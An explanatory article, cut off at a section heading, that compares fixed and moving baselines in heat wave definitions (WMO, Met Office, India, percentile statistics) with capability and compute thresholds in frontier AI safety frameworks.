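# Fixed and moving baselines for AI safety thresholds, compared with heat wave definitions

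## What is the difference between an absolute trigger and a relative one?

Many safety rules work through a trigger, a condition that calls for a stated action when it is met. A weather service issues a heat warning when the forecast passes a certain temperature. An AI company tightens its security when it finds that one of its models can help a novice make a biological weapon. The threshold is the level that the temperature or the model's ability has to pass, and whoever writes the rule must decide where to set it and whether it should stay fixed.

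Meteorologists can call a day hot because it passes 40 °C, or because it is far warmer than usual for the place and season. Since the climate is warming, "usual" can mean the old climate or the current one. Governments and AI developers face a similar choice over frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. An ability that only the best model has one year can be ordinary the next. An absolute trigger is a fixed ability or amount of computing. A relative trigger compares each model with something else, such as its competitors, the technology of an earlier year or the performance of human experts.

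An absolute threshold is a limit set without comparison to what is normal, such as 40 °C. A relative threshold is a distance from a baseline, which is whatever a new value is compared with. In "5 °C above the average July afternoon of 1961–1990", the baseline is that average, and the reference period is the thirty years it covers.

Weather services have good reason to compare temperatures with what is normal locally, because a single threshold for dangerous cold would fit some regions badly. The World Meteorological Organization's *Guidelines on the Definition and Characterization of Extreme Weather and Climate Events* (2023) give the example of a cold wave in northern India in the winter of 2011–2012. Hundreds of people died for lack of shelter, at temperatures that northern Europeans regard as normal in spring or autumn.

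*Quantifying heat extremes in a changing climate* (McKinnon, 2025) compares absolute and relative limits. People usually choose an absolute limit because of some impact on health, crops or infrastructure, so some places exceed it all the time and others never do. A relative limit, such as the temperature that only the hottest 5% of days exceed, makes extremes equally common everywhere by design, but it generally isn't tied to any particular impact. The choice of baseline affects every relative limit but no absolute limit.

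### Relative does not mean moving

A relative threshold does not have to move as conditions change. For example, a limit of 5 °C above the 1961–1990 summer average is relative, but later temperatures cannot change that average because the baseline period is over. For a single city, the limit is therefore a specific temperature that stays fixed, just as an absolute limit does.

A relative threshold drifts when its reference period changes. *Baseline matters*, a paper on marine heat waves by Smith, Sen Gupta and colleagues, distinguishes three kinds of baseline. A fixed baseline always uses the same reference period. A shifting baseline, as the paper calls it, changes the period often; for example, each year's threshold might come from the previous thirty years. The third kind, which the WMO recommends, replaces the reference period every ten years (the current one is 1991–2020). Over a few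 decades, both the second and third kinds move, the second gradually and the third in steps.

That leaves three designs. Let *T* be the day's temperature, *L* a chosen limit, *B* the baseline for the place and season, and *d* a chosen distance.

- **Absolute limit:** the trigger fires when *T* > *L*, everywhere and in every year.
- **Limit relative to a fixed baseline:** it fires when *T* > *B* + *d*, where *B* differs from place to place and stays the same from year to year.
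- **Limit relative to a moving baseline:** it fires when *T* > *B*(*t*) + *d*, where *B* also depends on the time *t*.

An invented example shows how absolute and relative triggers can give different results. Two cities each reach 32 °C on a July afternoon in 1995 and again in 2025. In the cool city, the average July afternoon was 26 °C in 1961–1990 and 28 °C in 1991–2020. In the hot city, the averages were 34 °C and 36 °C. The absolute limit is 30 °C, and the two relative limits, one fixed and one moving, are each 5 °C above average. The moving limit uses the latest thirty-year average available at the start of the decade.

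| Reading of 32 °C in | Absolute limit | 5 °C above the 1961–1990 average | 5 °C above the latest thirty-year average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cool city, 1995 | 30 °C: fires | 31 °C: fires | 31 °C: fires |
| Cool city, 2025 | 30 °C: fires | 31 °C: fires | 33 °C: does not fire |
| Hot city, 1995 | 30 °C: fires | 39 °C: does not fire | 39 °C: does not fire |
| Hot city, 2025 | 30 °C: fires | 39 °C: does not fire | 41 °C: does not fire |

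The absolute limit fires all four times, even in the hot city, where 32 °C is cooler than a usual afternoon. Both relative limits distinguish the two cities. Only the moving baseline distinguishes the decades, and only in the cool city, where 32 °C no longer sets off the trigger in 2025 because the average has risen by two degrees. The calculation doesn't show whether people there bear 32 °C any better than they did in 1995. The choice of baseline also changes how real events appear. PreventionWeb's *New study reveals impact of baseline choice on 2022 Yangtze River valley* describes a study in which the area of record-breaking daily heat during the valley's 2022 heat wave shrinks to the Sichuan Basin when measured against a ten-year moving baseline.

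All three designs exist in AI policy. A limit of 10^25 arithmetic operations in training is absolute. The developer OpenAI's rule on biological and chemical weapons is relative to a fixed baseline, the tools available in 2021. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with unlimited access to those tools. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reproduces the rule.

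A single word can determine whether a baseline moves. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) point out that an official British definition of frontier AI from 2023 covered models that match or exceed "today's most advanced models". The 2024 version dropped "today's", which implies that the frontier advances as models become more capable. Even "today's" is ambiguous, since a reader in 2026 may well take it to mean 2026. A definition with a moving baseline becomes a moving trigger once someone attaches a duty to it.

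AI has no close equivalent of the two cities, because there is roughly one frontier for the whole world. An absolute limit and a limit relative to a fixed baseline therefore behave much alike, and nearly all the difficulty comes from change over time. The two limits still differ in practice, because an evaluator applying the 2021 rule has to work out what a novice could have done with the tools of 2021.

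### From a capability threshold to a safeguard

A safety framework is a developer's published policy that links capability thresholds to safeguards. A capability threshold is a specified ability that calls for stronger protection once a model has it. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the first such policy in September 2023. It paired levels of capability with the measures needed to keep catastrophic risk acceptable. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic also committed to pause if it could not put those measures in place in time. By December 2025, METR had counted twelve companies with published policies, nine of which contained capability thresholds.

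Developers usually start with a threat model, a plausible path by which an AI model could lead to a catastrophe. They then work out what ability a model would need to follow that path, and that ability becomes the threshold. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists thresholds and their safeguards in a table. One row covers AI systems that can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. The safeguards for that row include filters that block dangerous exchanges, access controls for trusted users who need an exemption, constant attempts by testers to get round the filters, and security controls.

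Developers use tests called evaluations to determine whether a model has the ability that would trigger safeguards. Some are sets of questions written by experts. Others are uplift trials, in which novices attempt a task with the model's help and a comparison group attempts it without. These trials need a baseline even if the policy doesn't mention one. Researchers have to decide whether the comparison group gets a library, a search engine or last year's AI model, and the measured uplift depends on that choice.

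OpenAI's model Astra went through the whole sequence in the summer of 2026. In April 2025, OpenAI had reduced its framework to two levels, High for capabilities that could amplify existing pathways to severe harm and Critical for capabilities that could open up unprecedented ones. A High model needs safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended, important systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a general goal.

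On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* announced that early evaluations could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, met the Critical threshold. This uncertainty was enough to trigger the safeguards. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and monitored it wherever it acted as an agent, including in training. After more testing, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed on 1 September that the model met the threshold, the first to do so.

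The definition of Critical that OpenAI applied does not compare a model with other companies' models. Astra would have met it even if five competitors already had the same ability. The wording may change, though, because OpenAI was by then rewriting the framework, as *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported.

These policies base their thresholds on what a model can do, although the worry is about what harm will follow. Other industries set limits on risk itself. In US aviation, a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. Koessler and colleagues regard such risk thresholds as more principled, and would like companies to use them to help set capability thresholds. But they think that estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable to be the only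 basis for a release decision, because AI has no record of failures comparable to aviation's. A model's abilities are easier to test, though the harm also depends on who gets hold of the model and how well society has prepared.

Marginal risk is the risk a model adds to a stated baseline, as opposed to the total risk. In an example from Koessler and colleagues, a company accepts a 0.01% increase in the chance that a malicious actor obtains a biological weapon with its system's help. That increase is the marginal risk, and its size depends on what the actor could already do without the system.

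### Why compute stands in for capability

Some rules do not wait for an evaluation and look at how much computing went into a model. Training is the process in which a computer adjusts a model's internal numbers, its parameters, until the model predicts its data well. This takes an enormous amount of arithmetic. Training compute is the number of operations, counted in FLOP, short for floating-point operations; one FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers of the kind that computers store with a decimal point. (FLOP per second is a different quantity, the speed of a chip.)

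A common approximation is that training a language model takes six floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter for every token, which is a word or part of a word in the training text. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10^11 × 10^13, or 6 × 10^24 FLOP. This is below the 10^25 FLOP at which the EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers. Training the same model on 17 trillion tokens would exceed that threshold.

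Compute matters to regulators because models trained with more of it have tended to be more capable, and more capable models can do more harm. Koessler and colleagues describe compute as a proxy for capability and capability as a proxy for risk, with some accuracy lost at each step. But compute is easy to measure, and developers can forecast it before there is a finished model to test.

Compute is an unreliable proxy for capability. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, explains that better algorithms can produce dangerous abilities with less compute than experts once thought necessary. A compute limit can therefore miss a dangerous small model and leave evaluators with too many harmless large ones to check. The Forum and Koessler and colleagues would both use compute only as a first filter, to find the models that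 deserve a closer look. A compute limit is also fixed only in FLOP, because the capability a developer can get from 10^25 FLOP changes from year to year.

An absolute trigger applies to any model with a specified ability, such as carrying out some dangerous task, while a relative trigger applies to the most capable models in existence. Suppose that only one model can do the task in 2024, and that it is also among the most capable. Both triggers cover it. If forty models can do the task three years later, the absolute trigger covers all forty, while the relative one covers only the few most capable, which can probably do a good deal more. *Development of Future Heatwaves for Different Hazard Thresholds* (Vogel, Zscheischler and colleagues, 2020) shows the same difference in simulated climates. As the climate warmed, the number of hot days rose if the threshold for a hot day was fixed, but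 stayed the same if the threshold was recalculated along the way. People writing AI safety rules have to decide which kind of trigger each safeguard needs.

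## How do weather services decide what counts as a heat wave?

Weather services have never agreed on a single definition of a heat wave. The WMO surveyed its members before it wrote its 2023 guidelines, and its experts concluded that one standard might not suit every purpose. A service that warns hospitals may need a different threshold from one that tracks climate change, and a large country may need several.

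For international reports, the World Meteorological Organization loosely defines a heat wave as unusually hot weather that lasts at least two consecutive days. This definition sets no temperature threshold, so national weather services have to choose one, along with the baseline for what counts as unusual.

The guidelines also distinguish a heat wave from a warm spell. A warm spell is unusually warm for the time of year and can come in any season. A heat wave has to be hot by the standards of the whole year, so it mostly comes in summer. The Bjerknes Centre, a climate research institute in Norway, gives the example of a week at 15 °C in January in Troms, in the far north. That would be very unusual, but not everyone would call it a heat wave.

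### Degrees above normal

The simplest relative definition sets the threshold a fixed number of degrees above the local average. Maps in *Climate Change 2001*, a report by the UN's climate science panel, the IPCC, use an index of this kind. The index is the length of the longest run of at least six days when the maximum temperature was more than 5 °C above the 1961–1990 normal for the date. If the normal maximum for 10 July is 24 °C, that day counts when the temperature passes 29 °C.

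The maps compare the first and second halves of a period from about 1946 to 1999. A fixed baseline suits this comparison because days in 1950 and 1995 must be measured against the same standard. People later came to treat the index as the official definition. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Health Journalism Glossary*, for example, attributes a slightly different version to the WMO, with five or more days at least 5 °C above average. The WMO's 2023 guidelines use the two-day formula instead.

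An afternoon 5 °C above average is much rarer in some climates than in others. On a small tropical island, where the sea keeps afternoon temperatures within two or three degrees of the average, six such afternoons in a row might never happen. Far inland, one may be unremarkable.

### How a percentile threshold works

Percentile thresholds solve this problem by taking account of how much the temperature usually varies. The 90th percentile of a set of temperatures is the value that separates the hottest tenth from the rest. A common index gives the percentage of days whose maximum is above the 90th percentile for that date. TCCIP's *Atlas of Taiwan Climate Change Key Indices*, from a Taiwanese climate data service, describes the method, which uses a five-day window and the years 1961–1990. For 15 July, the calculation goes like this:

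1. Take the maximum temperatures of 13, 14, 15, 16 and 17 July in each of the thirty years. This gives 150 readings.
2. Sort them from coolest to hottest.
3. Set the threshold between the 135th and 136th readings, so that fifteen of the 150 lie above it.

For 16 July, the window moves forward one day, to 14–18 July. Repeating this through the year gives every date its own threshold, higher in summer than in winter.

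Weather services use the window because thirty readings are too few to set a reliable threshold. If they used 15 July alone, only three readings would lie above the threshold, and one unusual summer could shift it noticeably. A two-month window would supply plenty of readings but mix midsummer with cooler weeks.

Suppose two towns both have an average July maximum of 30 °C. In the first, where temperatures vary little, the hottest tenth of July days starts at 32 °C. In the second, where they vary more, it starts at 37 °C. A rule of 5 °C above average sets the limit at 35 °C in both towns, which is very rare in the first and fairly common in the second. A 90th-percentile rule sets the limit at 32 °C in the first town and 37 °C in the second, so about a tenth of July days in the reference period exceed the limit in each.

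A tenth of all days is more than thirty-six a year, and many of those are isolated or fall in winter. A heat wave definition therefore also needs a minimum duration, a stricter percentile or a restriction to summer. A related index counts only hot days that occur in runs of at least six. The Bjerknes Centre describes a version for June, in which the temperature stays in the top 10% of June readings for at least five days.

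The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) publishes a much stricter indicator. It counts runs of at least three days above the 99th percentile of all daily maximums from May to September. At 153 days a year, a thirty-year reference period contains 4,590 readings. Only about 46 of them exceed the threshold, or one or two a year on average, and some of those don't fall within a run of three days. Since a single threshold covers all five months, even a day that is unusually hot for early May will rarely reach it.

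### The UK's county thresholds

Britain's national weather service, the Met Office, sets a threshold temperature for each county. A heat wave occurs when a place reaches its county's threshold on at least three days in a row. According to the Met Office's *What is a heatwave?*, the thresholds come from daily maximum temperatures in 1991–2020 for 15 July, the middle of the meteorological summer. People in Surrey see a single number, 28 °C, but it is set relative to the county's past temperatures.

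The first version of these thresholds used a 1981–2010 baseline. In March 2022 the Met Office announced that it was moving to 1991–2020, and the threshold rose by 1 °C in eight counties.

| Counties | Threshold from 1981–2010 | Threshold from 1991–2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Surrey, Berkshire, Buckinghamshire, Bedfordshire, Hertfordshire, Cambridgeshire | 27 °C | 28 °C |
| Lincolnshire | 26 °C | 27 °C |
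| East Riding of Yorkshire | 25 °C | 26 °C |

The Met Office revised the definition so that it would describe heat waves relative to the "current" climate, according to its *UK Climate Change in action* (2022). It had always planned to update the definition as the climate changed. The eight counties form a band from Surrey to east Yorkshire, and parts of central and eastern England have warmed faster than the rest of the country.

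But none of these counties had warmed by a full degree between the two periods. In the Royal Meteorological Society's *Shifting the baseline for UK heatwaves* (2022), Mark McCarthy, who leads the Met Office team responsible for the UK's climate records, explained the jump. The UK average rose by only 0.3 °C, but the Met Office rounds the thresholds to whole degrees to keep them simple. A hypothetical county whose unrounded threshold rose from 27.3 °C to 27.6 °C would move from 27 °C to 28 °C, while one that went from 27.0 °C to 27.3 °C would stay at 27 °C.

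McCarthy also addressed the objection that a rising threshold hides climate change by leading people to accept as normal what their parents would have found extreme. He answered that the definition exists to help the Met Office talk to the public during hot weather. For that purpose, heat waves should be common enough to match what people call a heat wave, but not so common that the term becomes meaningless. In Berkshire, three or four days a year met a threshold of 26 °C in 1961–1990, and three or four met a threshold of 28 °C in 1991–2020. He expected the current threshold to rise to 29 °C at some point.

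Other publications, such as the Met Office's annual *State of the UK Climate*, track the warming. That seems a good answer as long as people read them. McCarthy also says there is no evidence that past updates made climate change harder to communicate, but this point is weaker because he cites no study that looked for such an effect.

The 1991–2020 thresholds were still in force in the summer of 2026. The Met Office's *UK heatwaves* (2026) also applies them to the past, listing heat waves back to 1900. The longest, in 1995, lasted 39 days, counting every day on which at least one UK station met the definition. The second longest, at 37 days, ended on 5 August 2026. The famous summer of 1976 had separate spells of 23 and 22 days.

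The Met Office updates its baseline for describing current weather but keeps it fixed for comparing summers. The updates can still affect those comparisons a little. If Surrey's threshold rises to 29 °C in the 2030s and the Met Office recalculates its list of past heat waves, an afternoon of 28.5 °C there in 1976 will no longer count towards one.

### India's hybrid rule

The India Meteorological Department combines absolute and relative limits. A station's temperature must reach 40 °C on the plains or 30 °C in the hills before its weather can count as a heat wave. Kumar's *Heat wave vulnerable areas and early warning system of IMD*, a presentation from the department, adds a threshold of 37 °C for the coast. Once a station reaches its threshold, it qualifies if its maximum temperature is at least 4.5 °C above normal, and the heat wave is severe if the maximum is more than 6.4 °C above normal.

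A maximum of 45 °C or more also counts as a heat wave, whatever the normal is, and 47 °C or more counts as a severe one. The department divides the country into subdivisions and declares a heat wave on the second consecutive day that at least two stations in the same subdivision meet the criteria.

If a station on the plains with a normal maximum of 38 °C reaches 43 °C, it qualifies because it is above the 40 °C minimum and 5 °C above normal. If a plains station in a hotter district, where the normal maximum is 42 °C, reaches 45.5 °C, its departure from normal of 3.5 °C is too small, but it still qualifies because it has passed 45 °C.

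The minimum threshold matters in cooler places and seasons. A plains station that reaches 39 °C against a normal of 33 °C doesn't qualify, even though it is 6 °C above normal.

For a station on the plains, the whole rule comes down to one threshold. If *N* is the normal maximum, a day qualifies when its temperature reaches *N* + 4.5 °C, except that the threshold never falls below 40 °C or rises above 45 °C:

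threshold = min(45, max(40, *N* + 4.5))

| Normal maximum | 4.5 °C above normal | Temperature that qualifies |
|---|---|---|
| 33 °C | 37.5 °C | 40 °C (the minimum decides) |
| 36 °C | 40.5 °C | 40.5 °C |
| 39 °C | 43.5 °C | 43.5 °C |
| 42 °C | 46.5 °C | 45 °C (the absolute limit decides) |

The normal affects the result only when it is between 35.5 °C and 40.5 °C. Outside that range, the Indian rule works as an absolute threshold. This also limits the effect of a moving baseline. If a station's normal rises from 39 °C to 40 °C and the department updates its figures, the threshold rises from 43.5 °C to 44.5 °C. Once the normal reaches 40.5 °C, the threshold stays at 45 °C, however much warmer the place becomes.

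Under the cap, if the normal somewhere reached 44 °C, an afternoon only slightly hotter than usual would qualify, and the department might declare heat waves for much of the season. Whether that is a fault depends on what the declaration is for. People who work outdoors at 45 °C are in danger even if it was nearly as hot the week before. But if a declaration is almost always in force, they can't use it to tell which days are the worst.

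The definition with the 45 °C limit is probably the most useful of the weather definitions for someone designing an AI rule, because it shows that a trigger can follow a moving baseline up to a fixed limit. The AI counterpart of that limit would be an ability so dangerous that it requires safeguards no matter how many models already have it.

### Heat warnings

In Britain, declaring a heat wave has few automatic consequences. According to the Met Office's *Heat alerts explained as Europe faces extreme temperatures*, the definition does not include effects on health or infrastructure and is separate from any warning system. The Met Office often declares a heat wave when nobody has issued a warning.

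Two other systems warn of dangerous heat. The UK Health Security Agency issues Heat Health Alerts for England, graded yellow, amber and red. It considers how heat builds up over several days and whether the nights are cool enough for people to recover, so it can issue an alert at temperatures that are not exceptional. The Met Office's Extreme Heat warnings cover the whole UK and concern wider disruption, including to transport and power. Raising Surrey's threshold to 28 °C therefore changed what forecasters call a heat wave there, but not the test for either warning. The objection that the Met Office was normalising dangerous heat is weaker because hospitals do not act on the heat wave threshold.

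Heat warning thresholds vary across the United States. Regional and district offices of the National Weather Service set them based on the local climate, at heat index values that threaten people in the area, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists. The heat index combines temperature and humidity into a measure of how hot it feels, because sweat evaporates slowly in humid air and cools the body less. An afternoon of 32 °C feels like about 33 °C at 40% relative humidity and about 41 °C at 70%.

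A newer National Weather Service forecast, HeatRisk, rates each day from 0 (little or no risk) to 4 (extreme). The rating depends on how unusual the heat is for the place and date, how long it lasts, and whether it eases at night. It also draws on Centers for Disease Control and Prevention data about the temperatures at which heat has harmed people. HeatRisk thus compares temperatures with normal, but how much a departure matters depends on evidence of harm.

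UNDRR, the UN's office for disaster risk reduction, lists more than a dozen other measures that appear in heat warning definitions elsewhere. They include Canada's humidex, the wet-bulb globe temperature and the Excess Heat Factor, which accounts for how accustomed people are to the heat.

### Two baselines for two jobs

Most weather services follow the World Meteorological Organization's system for climate normals, which are thirty-year averages of the weather at a place. Meteorologists chose thirty years partly because that was all the data they had when they first recommended the length. Ten to twelve years of data work about as well for predicting ordinary conditions, at least for averages.

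According to the WMO's (2017) guidelines on calculating climate normals, people use normals to judge what weather to expect in the near future, and scientists use them as a benchmark for measuring long-term change. One reference period could serve both purposes in a stable climate, but not in a warming one, because good forecasts need recent data and the benchmark has to stay fixed.

The old system served neither purpose especially well. Standard normals covered separate thirty-year blocks, such as 1931–1960 and 1961–1990, so the official normals could be three decades out of date before new ones replaced them. In 2015 the World Meteorological Congress, the meeting of the WMO's member countries, gave each purpose its own baseline.

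For everyday use, the standard normal became the latest thirty-year period ending in a year that ends in 0, so the next update will follow the end of 2030. Updating every year would give better predictions, but the WMO judged it impractical for many countries. For measuring climate change, the congress kept 1961–1990, which members are to use permanently unless there are compelling scientific reasons to change it.

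The WMO's *Recueil par l'OMM des normales climatologiques standard pour la période 1991-2020* (2021), a letter to national weather services with background notes in English, illustrates the first job with a planner in 2022 who wants to estimate energy demand for 2023 to 2025. The averages for 1961–1990 would probably mislead the planner, since winters and summers have both changed, and those for 1991–2020 would work much better. The second job requires a stable reference period, because a new one can change a year from "above average" to "below average" even though the year's weather was the same.

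This relabelling can confuse the public. In another example from the letter, a region has warmed for two decades, and nearly every recent year has been "warmer than normal" against 1961–1990. After a switch to 1991–2020, more years are "normal" or even "cooler than normal", and someone who reads only the labels may think the warming has stopped. The WMO therefore urges services to name the reference period on every product that uses one, and to publish an explanation whenever they change it.

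Updating climate normals can lower them as well as raise them. The WMO's *Updated 30-year reference period reflects changing climate* (2021) reports that when the United States moved from 1981–2010 to 1991–2020, normal temperatures fell in the Northern Plains and Upper Midwest, especially in spring, while the South and Southwest became considerably warmer. A moving baseline reflects conditions in the latest period, even where a region has cooled while the world has warmed.

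The WMO uses an even older baseline, 1850–1900, to track progress on the Paris Agreement. Under it, governments aim to keep global warming well below 2 °C above pre-industrial levels and to try to limit it to 1.5 °C. By 2020 the world was about 1.2 °C above the 1850–1900 level.

A moving baseline would make such a target meaningless. If the limit were 1.5 °C above the latest climate normal and the world warmed steadily by 0.2 °C per decade, it would never reach the limit, even after centuries. The middle of the latest thirty-year period is always about fifteen to twenty-five years in the past, so the current temperature would always be 0.3 to 0.5 °C above normal.

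## What changes when the reference period moves?

As the climate warms, the number of heat waves counted against a fixed reference period rises. Most of that increase disappears from the count if the reference period moves forward over time.

### How quickly an old threshold wears out

Suppose that daily temperatures for a place and time of year follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, with average *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, a measure of spread. About two thirds of days fall within one *σ* of the average. In any normal distribution, 10% of values lie more than 1.28*σ* above the average, so the 90th percentile of the reference period is *μ* + 1.28*σ*.

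Now let the average rise by *δ* while the threshold stays where it was. The threshold used to be 1.28*σ* above the average, and the gap is now 1.28*σ* − *δ*. Dividing by *σ* expresses the gap in standard deviations, which gives the share of days above the threshold:

share = 1 − Φ(1.28 − *δ*/*σ*)

Here Φ(*z*) is the fraction of a normal distribution that lies below the point *z* standard deviations above its average. If the average has risen by one standard deviation, the threshold is 0.28 standard deviations above the new average, so about 61% of days fall below it and 39% exceed it. For the 99th percentile, 2.33 replaces 1.28.

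| Rise in the average since the reference period | Days above the old 90th percentile | Days above the old 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 1% |
| 0.5*σ* | 22% | 3% |
| 1*σ* | 39% | 9% |
| 2*σ* | 76% | 37% |
| 3*σ* | 96% | 75% |

A threshold is saturated when it is exceeded so often that it no longer separates unusual cases from ordinary ones. The table has no exact point where this begins. When the average has risen by 1.28*σ*, the old 90th-percentile threshold equals the new average, and half of all days exceed it. By 2*σ*, the threshold is better for identifying cool days than hot ones. A stricter percentile delays saturation, but the number of days above it grows proportionally faster. After a rise of 1*σ*, days above the old 99th percentile are nine times as common as before, while days above the old 90th percentile are four times as common.

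The formula assumes that the whole distribution moves up without changing shape or spread, and that every date warms by the same amount. Real temperatures are only roughly normally distributed. The formula also counts individual hot days, so it doesn't show how many fall in runs long enough to make a heat wave. As the climate warms, neighbouring heat waves merge, so the number of separate events can eventually fall while the number of hot days keeps rising.

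The derivation also applies to limits on AI, because any limit taken from past values will saturate if the values keep rising. But AI developers have no equivalent of *σ* for their models' abilities, so only the direction of the effect carries over, not the percentages.

Climate models support the assumption that the rising average causes most of the increase in heat waves. Vogel and colleagues studied the 100 largest heat waves on land in each of 19 models under high emissions. With a fixed threshold, the median duration rose from about 10 days at 1 °C of global warming to 47 days at 3 °C. When they raised the threshold by as much as the average summer had warmed, the median duration rose only from 4 days to 5. This adjustment corrects only for the change in the average, so a large increase in variability would still have shown up in the results.

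The ratio *δ*/*σ* depends on what people are measuring. According to the Beijing Climate Center's *Rapid Attribution of July 2025 Extreme Heat in China* (2025), the average temperature in Northwest China that month was 2.82 °C above the 1961–1990 baseline, or 5.0 standard deviations. That implies a standard deviation of under 0.6 °C, because monthly averages vary much less than single afternoons do. If afternoons had a spread of 3 °C, the same 2.82 °C would be less than one standard deviation. (It was also one exceptional month, so it overstates *δ*, the lasting rise.)

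The choice of reference period changes trends as well as counts. The first half *σ* of warming after the reference period adds 12 percentage points to the share of hot days, the second adds 17 and the third adds 20. Two studies of the same decades of warming can therefore report different trends if one uses an older, colder reference period. *On the effect of reference periods on trends in percentile-based extreme temperature indices*, published in 2022, compared series with different reference periods and showed that they differed from the start and then moved further apart. Yosef (2020) compared 1961–1990 with 1988–2017 and warned that using different periods undermines comparisons between regions.

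### A moving baseline still lags

A weather service that recalculates its threshold every year from the previous thirty might expect 10% of days to exceed it. In a warming climate it will get more. The middle of the previous *N* years lies (*N* + 1)/2 years back, which is 15.5 years for a thirty-year baseline. If the climate warms by *r* degrees a year, the present is warmer than the baseline by

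*δ* = *r*(*N* + 1)/2

If warming is steady, the temperature gap between the present and the moving reference period stays the same, so the share of hot days settles above 10% instead of climbing towards 100%.

Suppose the average rises by 0.02*σ* a year. Fifty years after the middle of a fixed reference period, *δ* is 1*σ* and 39% of days are hot. With a trailing thirty-year baseline, *δ* stays at 0.31*σ*, so about one day in six is hot each year. If a service updates its baseline once a decade, the share of hot days rises from about one in six to one in five over ten years, then drops back at the update.

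Smith and colleagues tested this on artificial sea temperatures that warmed by 3 °C over 200 years, slowly at first and then faster. Against a trailing thirty-year baseline, the share of hot days rose from about 15% in 1931 to 20% in 2100 because the warming accelerated. With a trailing baseline, the count depends on how fast the climate is warming and hardly at all on how warm it has become. If the warming stopped, the share would fall back to 10% within thirty years, even though the climate would be hotter than any in the record.

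Shortening the reference period to ten years reduces the lag to 5.5 years, but a single freak summer then makes up a tenth of the data, and the random error in the average is about 1.7 times as large as with thirty years.

Another remedy, called detrending, is to estimate the long-term warming and subtract it from the data before setting the threshold. In the artificial series, this kept the share at 10% as long as the researchers removed the true warming. When they removed a straight line from warming that followed a curve, changes appeared that had nothing to do with the weather. With real data, nobody knows the true curve, and an overly flexible estimate can remove slow natural swings along with human-caused warming.

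Another drawback is that the threshold, as a percentile of recent temperatures, also adjusts to any growth in their spread. If the weather becomes more erratic, the hot days get hotter but no more frequent. A count based on detrended temperatures does show the change, because detrending removes only the rise in the average.

### Málaga and the Yangtze

Studies of observed heat waves on land show how much the baseline matters compared with the other parts of a definition. *Issues and challenges in defining a heat wave*, by Barcena-Martin, Molina and Ruiz-Sinoga, uses daily temperatures from five stations in the Spanish province of Málaga for 1971–2016. Spain's weather service compares every day of the year with the 95th percentile of July and August maximums in 1971–2000. The paper instead proposes a threshold for each calendar date, based on temperatures on that date and the dates on either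 side over the previous thirty years, and updated annually.

At the Málaga observatory, these thresholds rose by an average of 0.504 °C between 2001 and 2016. The new definition still yielded significantly more heat waves than the official one, even though higher thresholds should reduce the number, because it also set limits month by month. A warm spell in May or October will hardly ever pass a limit taken from July and August, but it can easily pass one taken from other Mays and Octobers. Those two months had the most events under the new definition.

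A fairer test in the appendix uses the 90th percentile for each date in both cases and changes only the reference period, from a fixed 1971–2000 to the previous thirty years. The totals were similar, but the moving baseline gave fewer heat waves from May to August and more in the rest of the year. Barcena-Martin and colleagues attribute this to thresholds that had risen in the warmer months and fallen in the others. That can't fully explain the result at the Málaga observatory, where their stricter 95th-percentile threshold rose on 279 of the 365 dates.

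By 2016 the moving reference period had advanced only fifteen years beyond the fixed one, so the formula would predict a modest effect. Other choices mattered more. Keeping the moving baseline but lowering the threshold from the 95th percentile to the 90th, with a slightly wider window of dates, increased the number of heat waves by 123%.

The baseline made a larger difference to the Yangtze valley's 2022 heat wave. Against a ten-year moving baseline, the area of record heat shrinks to the Sichuan Basin. *Quantifying the extremity of 2022 Chinese Yangtze River Valley daily hot extreme* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) puts the heat there at 2.52 standard deviations. Against a fixed baseline, the records extended across the upper and middle reaches of the river, according to the Chinese Academy of Sciences, whose Institute of Atmospheric Physics carried out the study. China had seen about thirteen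 events of greater magnitude since 1971.

So a heat wave can reach a record temperature and still be only about the fourteenth-largest departure from what had recently been normal. An engineer checking whether a power station can run at a given temperature needs to know the temperature itself, while the departure is more useful to a meteorologist asking what was unusual about the weather that summer.

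The study projects that, under high emissions, events like the one in the Sichuan Basin could return every two to twelve years by 2081–2100, and up to a quarter of mainland China could see heat more than five standard deviations above the baseline. With a moving baseline, the projected change is minimal. A moving baseline removes most of the warming by construction, so it would give nearly the same result whether or not anyone adapted. The result therefore gives little support to the academy's interpretation, in its summary, that continuous adaptation could reduce future risks. Zhou, one of the study's authors, acknowledges that the method assumes prompt adaptation and says that cutting emissions remains crucial.

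Even one routine update can noticeably change the results. China's official climate assessments switched their baseline from 1981–2010 to 1991–2020 in 2024. Li and Zhou also studied that change, and *New Study Reveals How Updating Climate Baselines Influences Detection of Extreme Events* (Chinese Academy of Sciences, 2025) gives their results. Hot extremes became 11% to 32% less prominent and cold extremes 10% to 38% more frequent. The date at which the warming of hot extremes stands out from natural variation moved back by up to eight years.

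The increase in cold extremes is the same effect in reverse. Under a fixed baseline, cold days become rarer as the climate warms. If the average rises by 1*σ*, the share of days below the old 10th percentile falls from 10% to about 1%. Updating the baseline raises the lower limit too, so some winter days that were ordinary by the old standard count as unusually cold by the new one.

### The marine heat wave dispute

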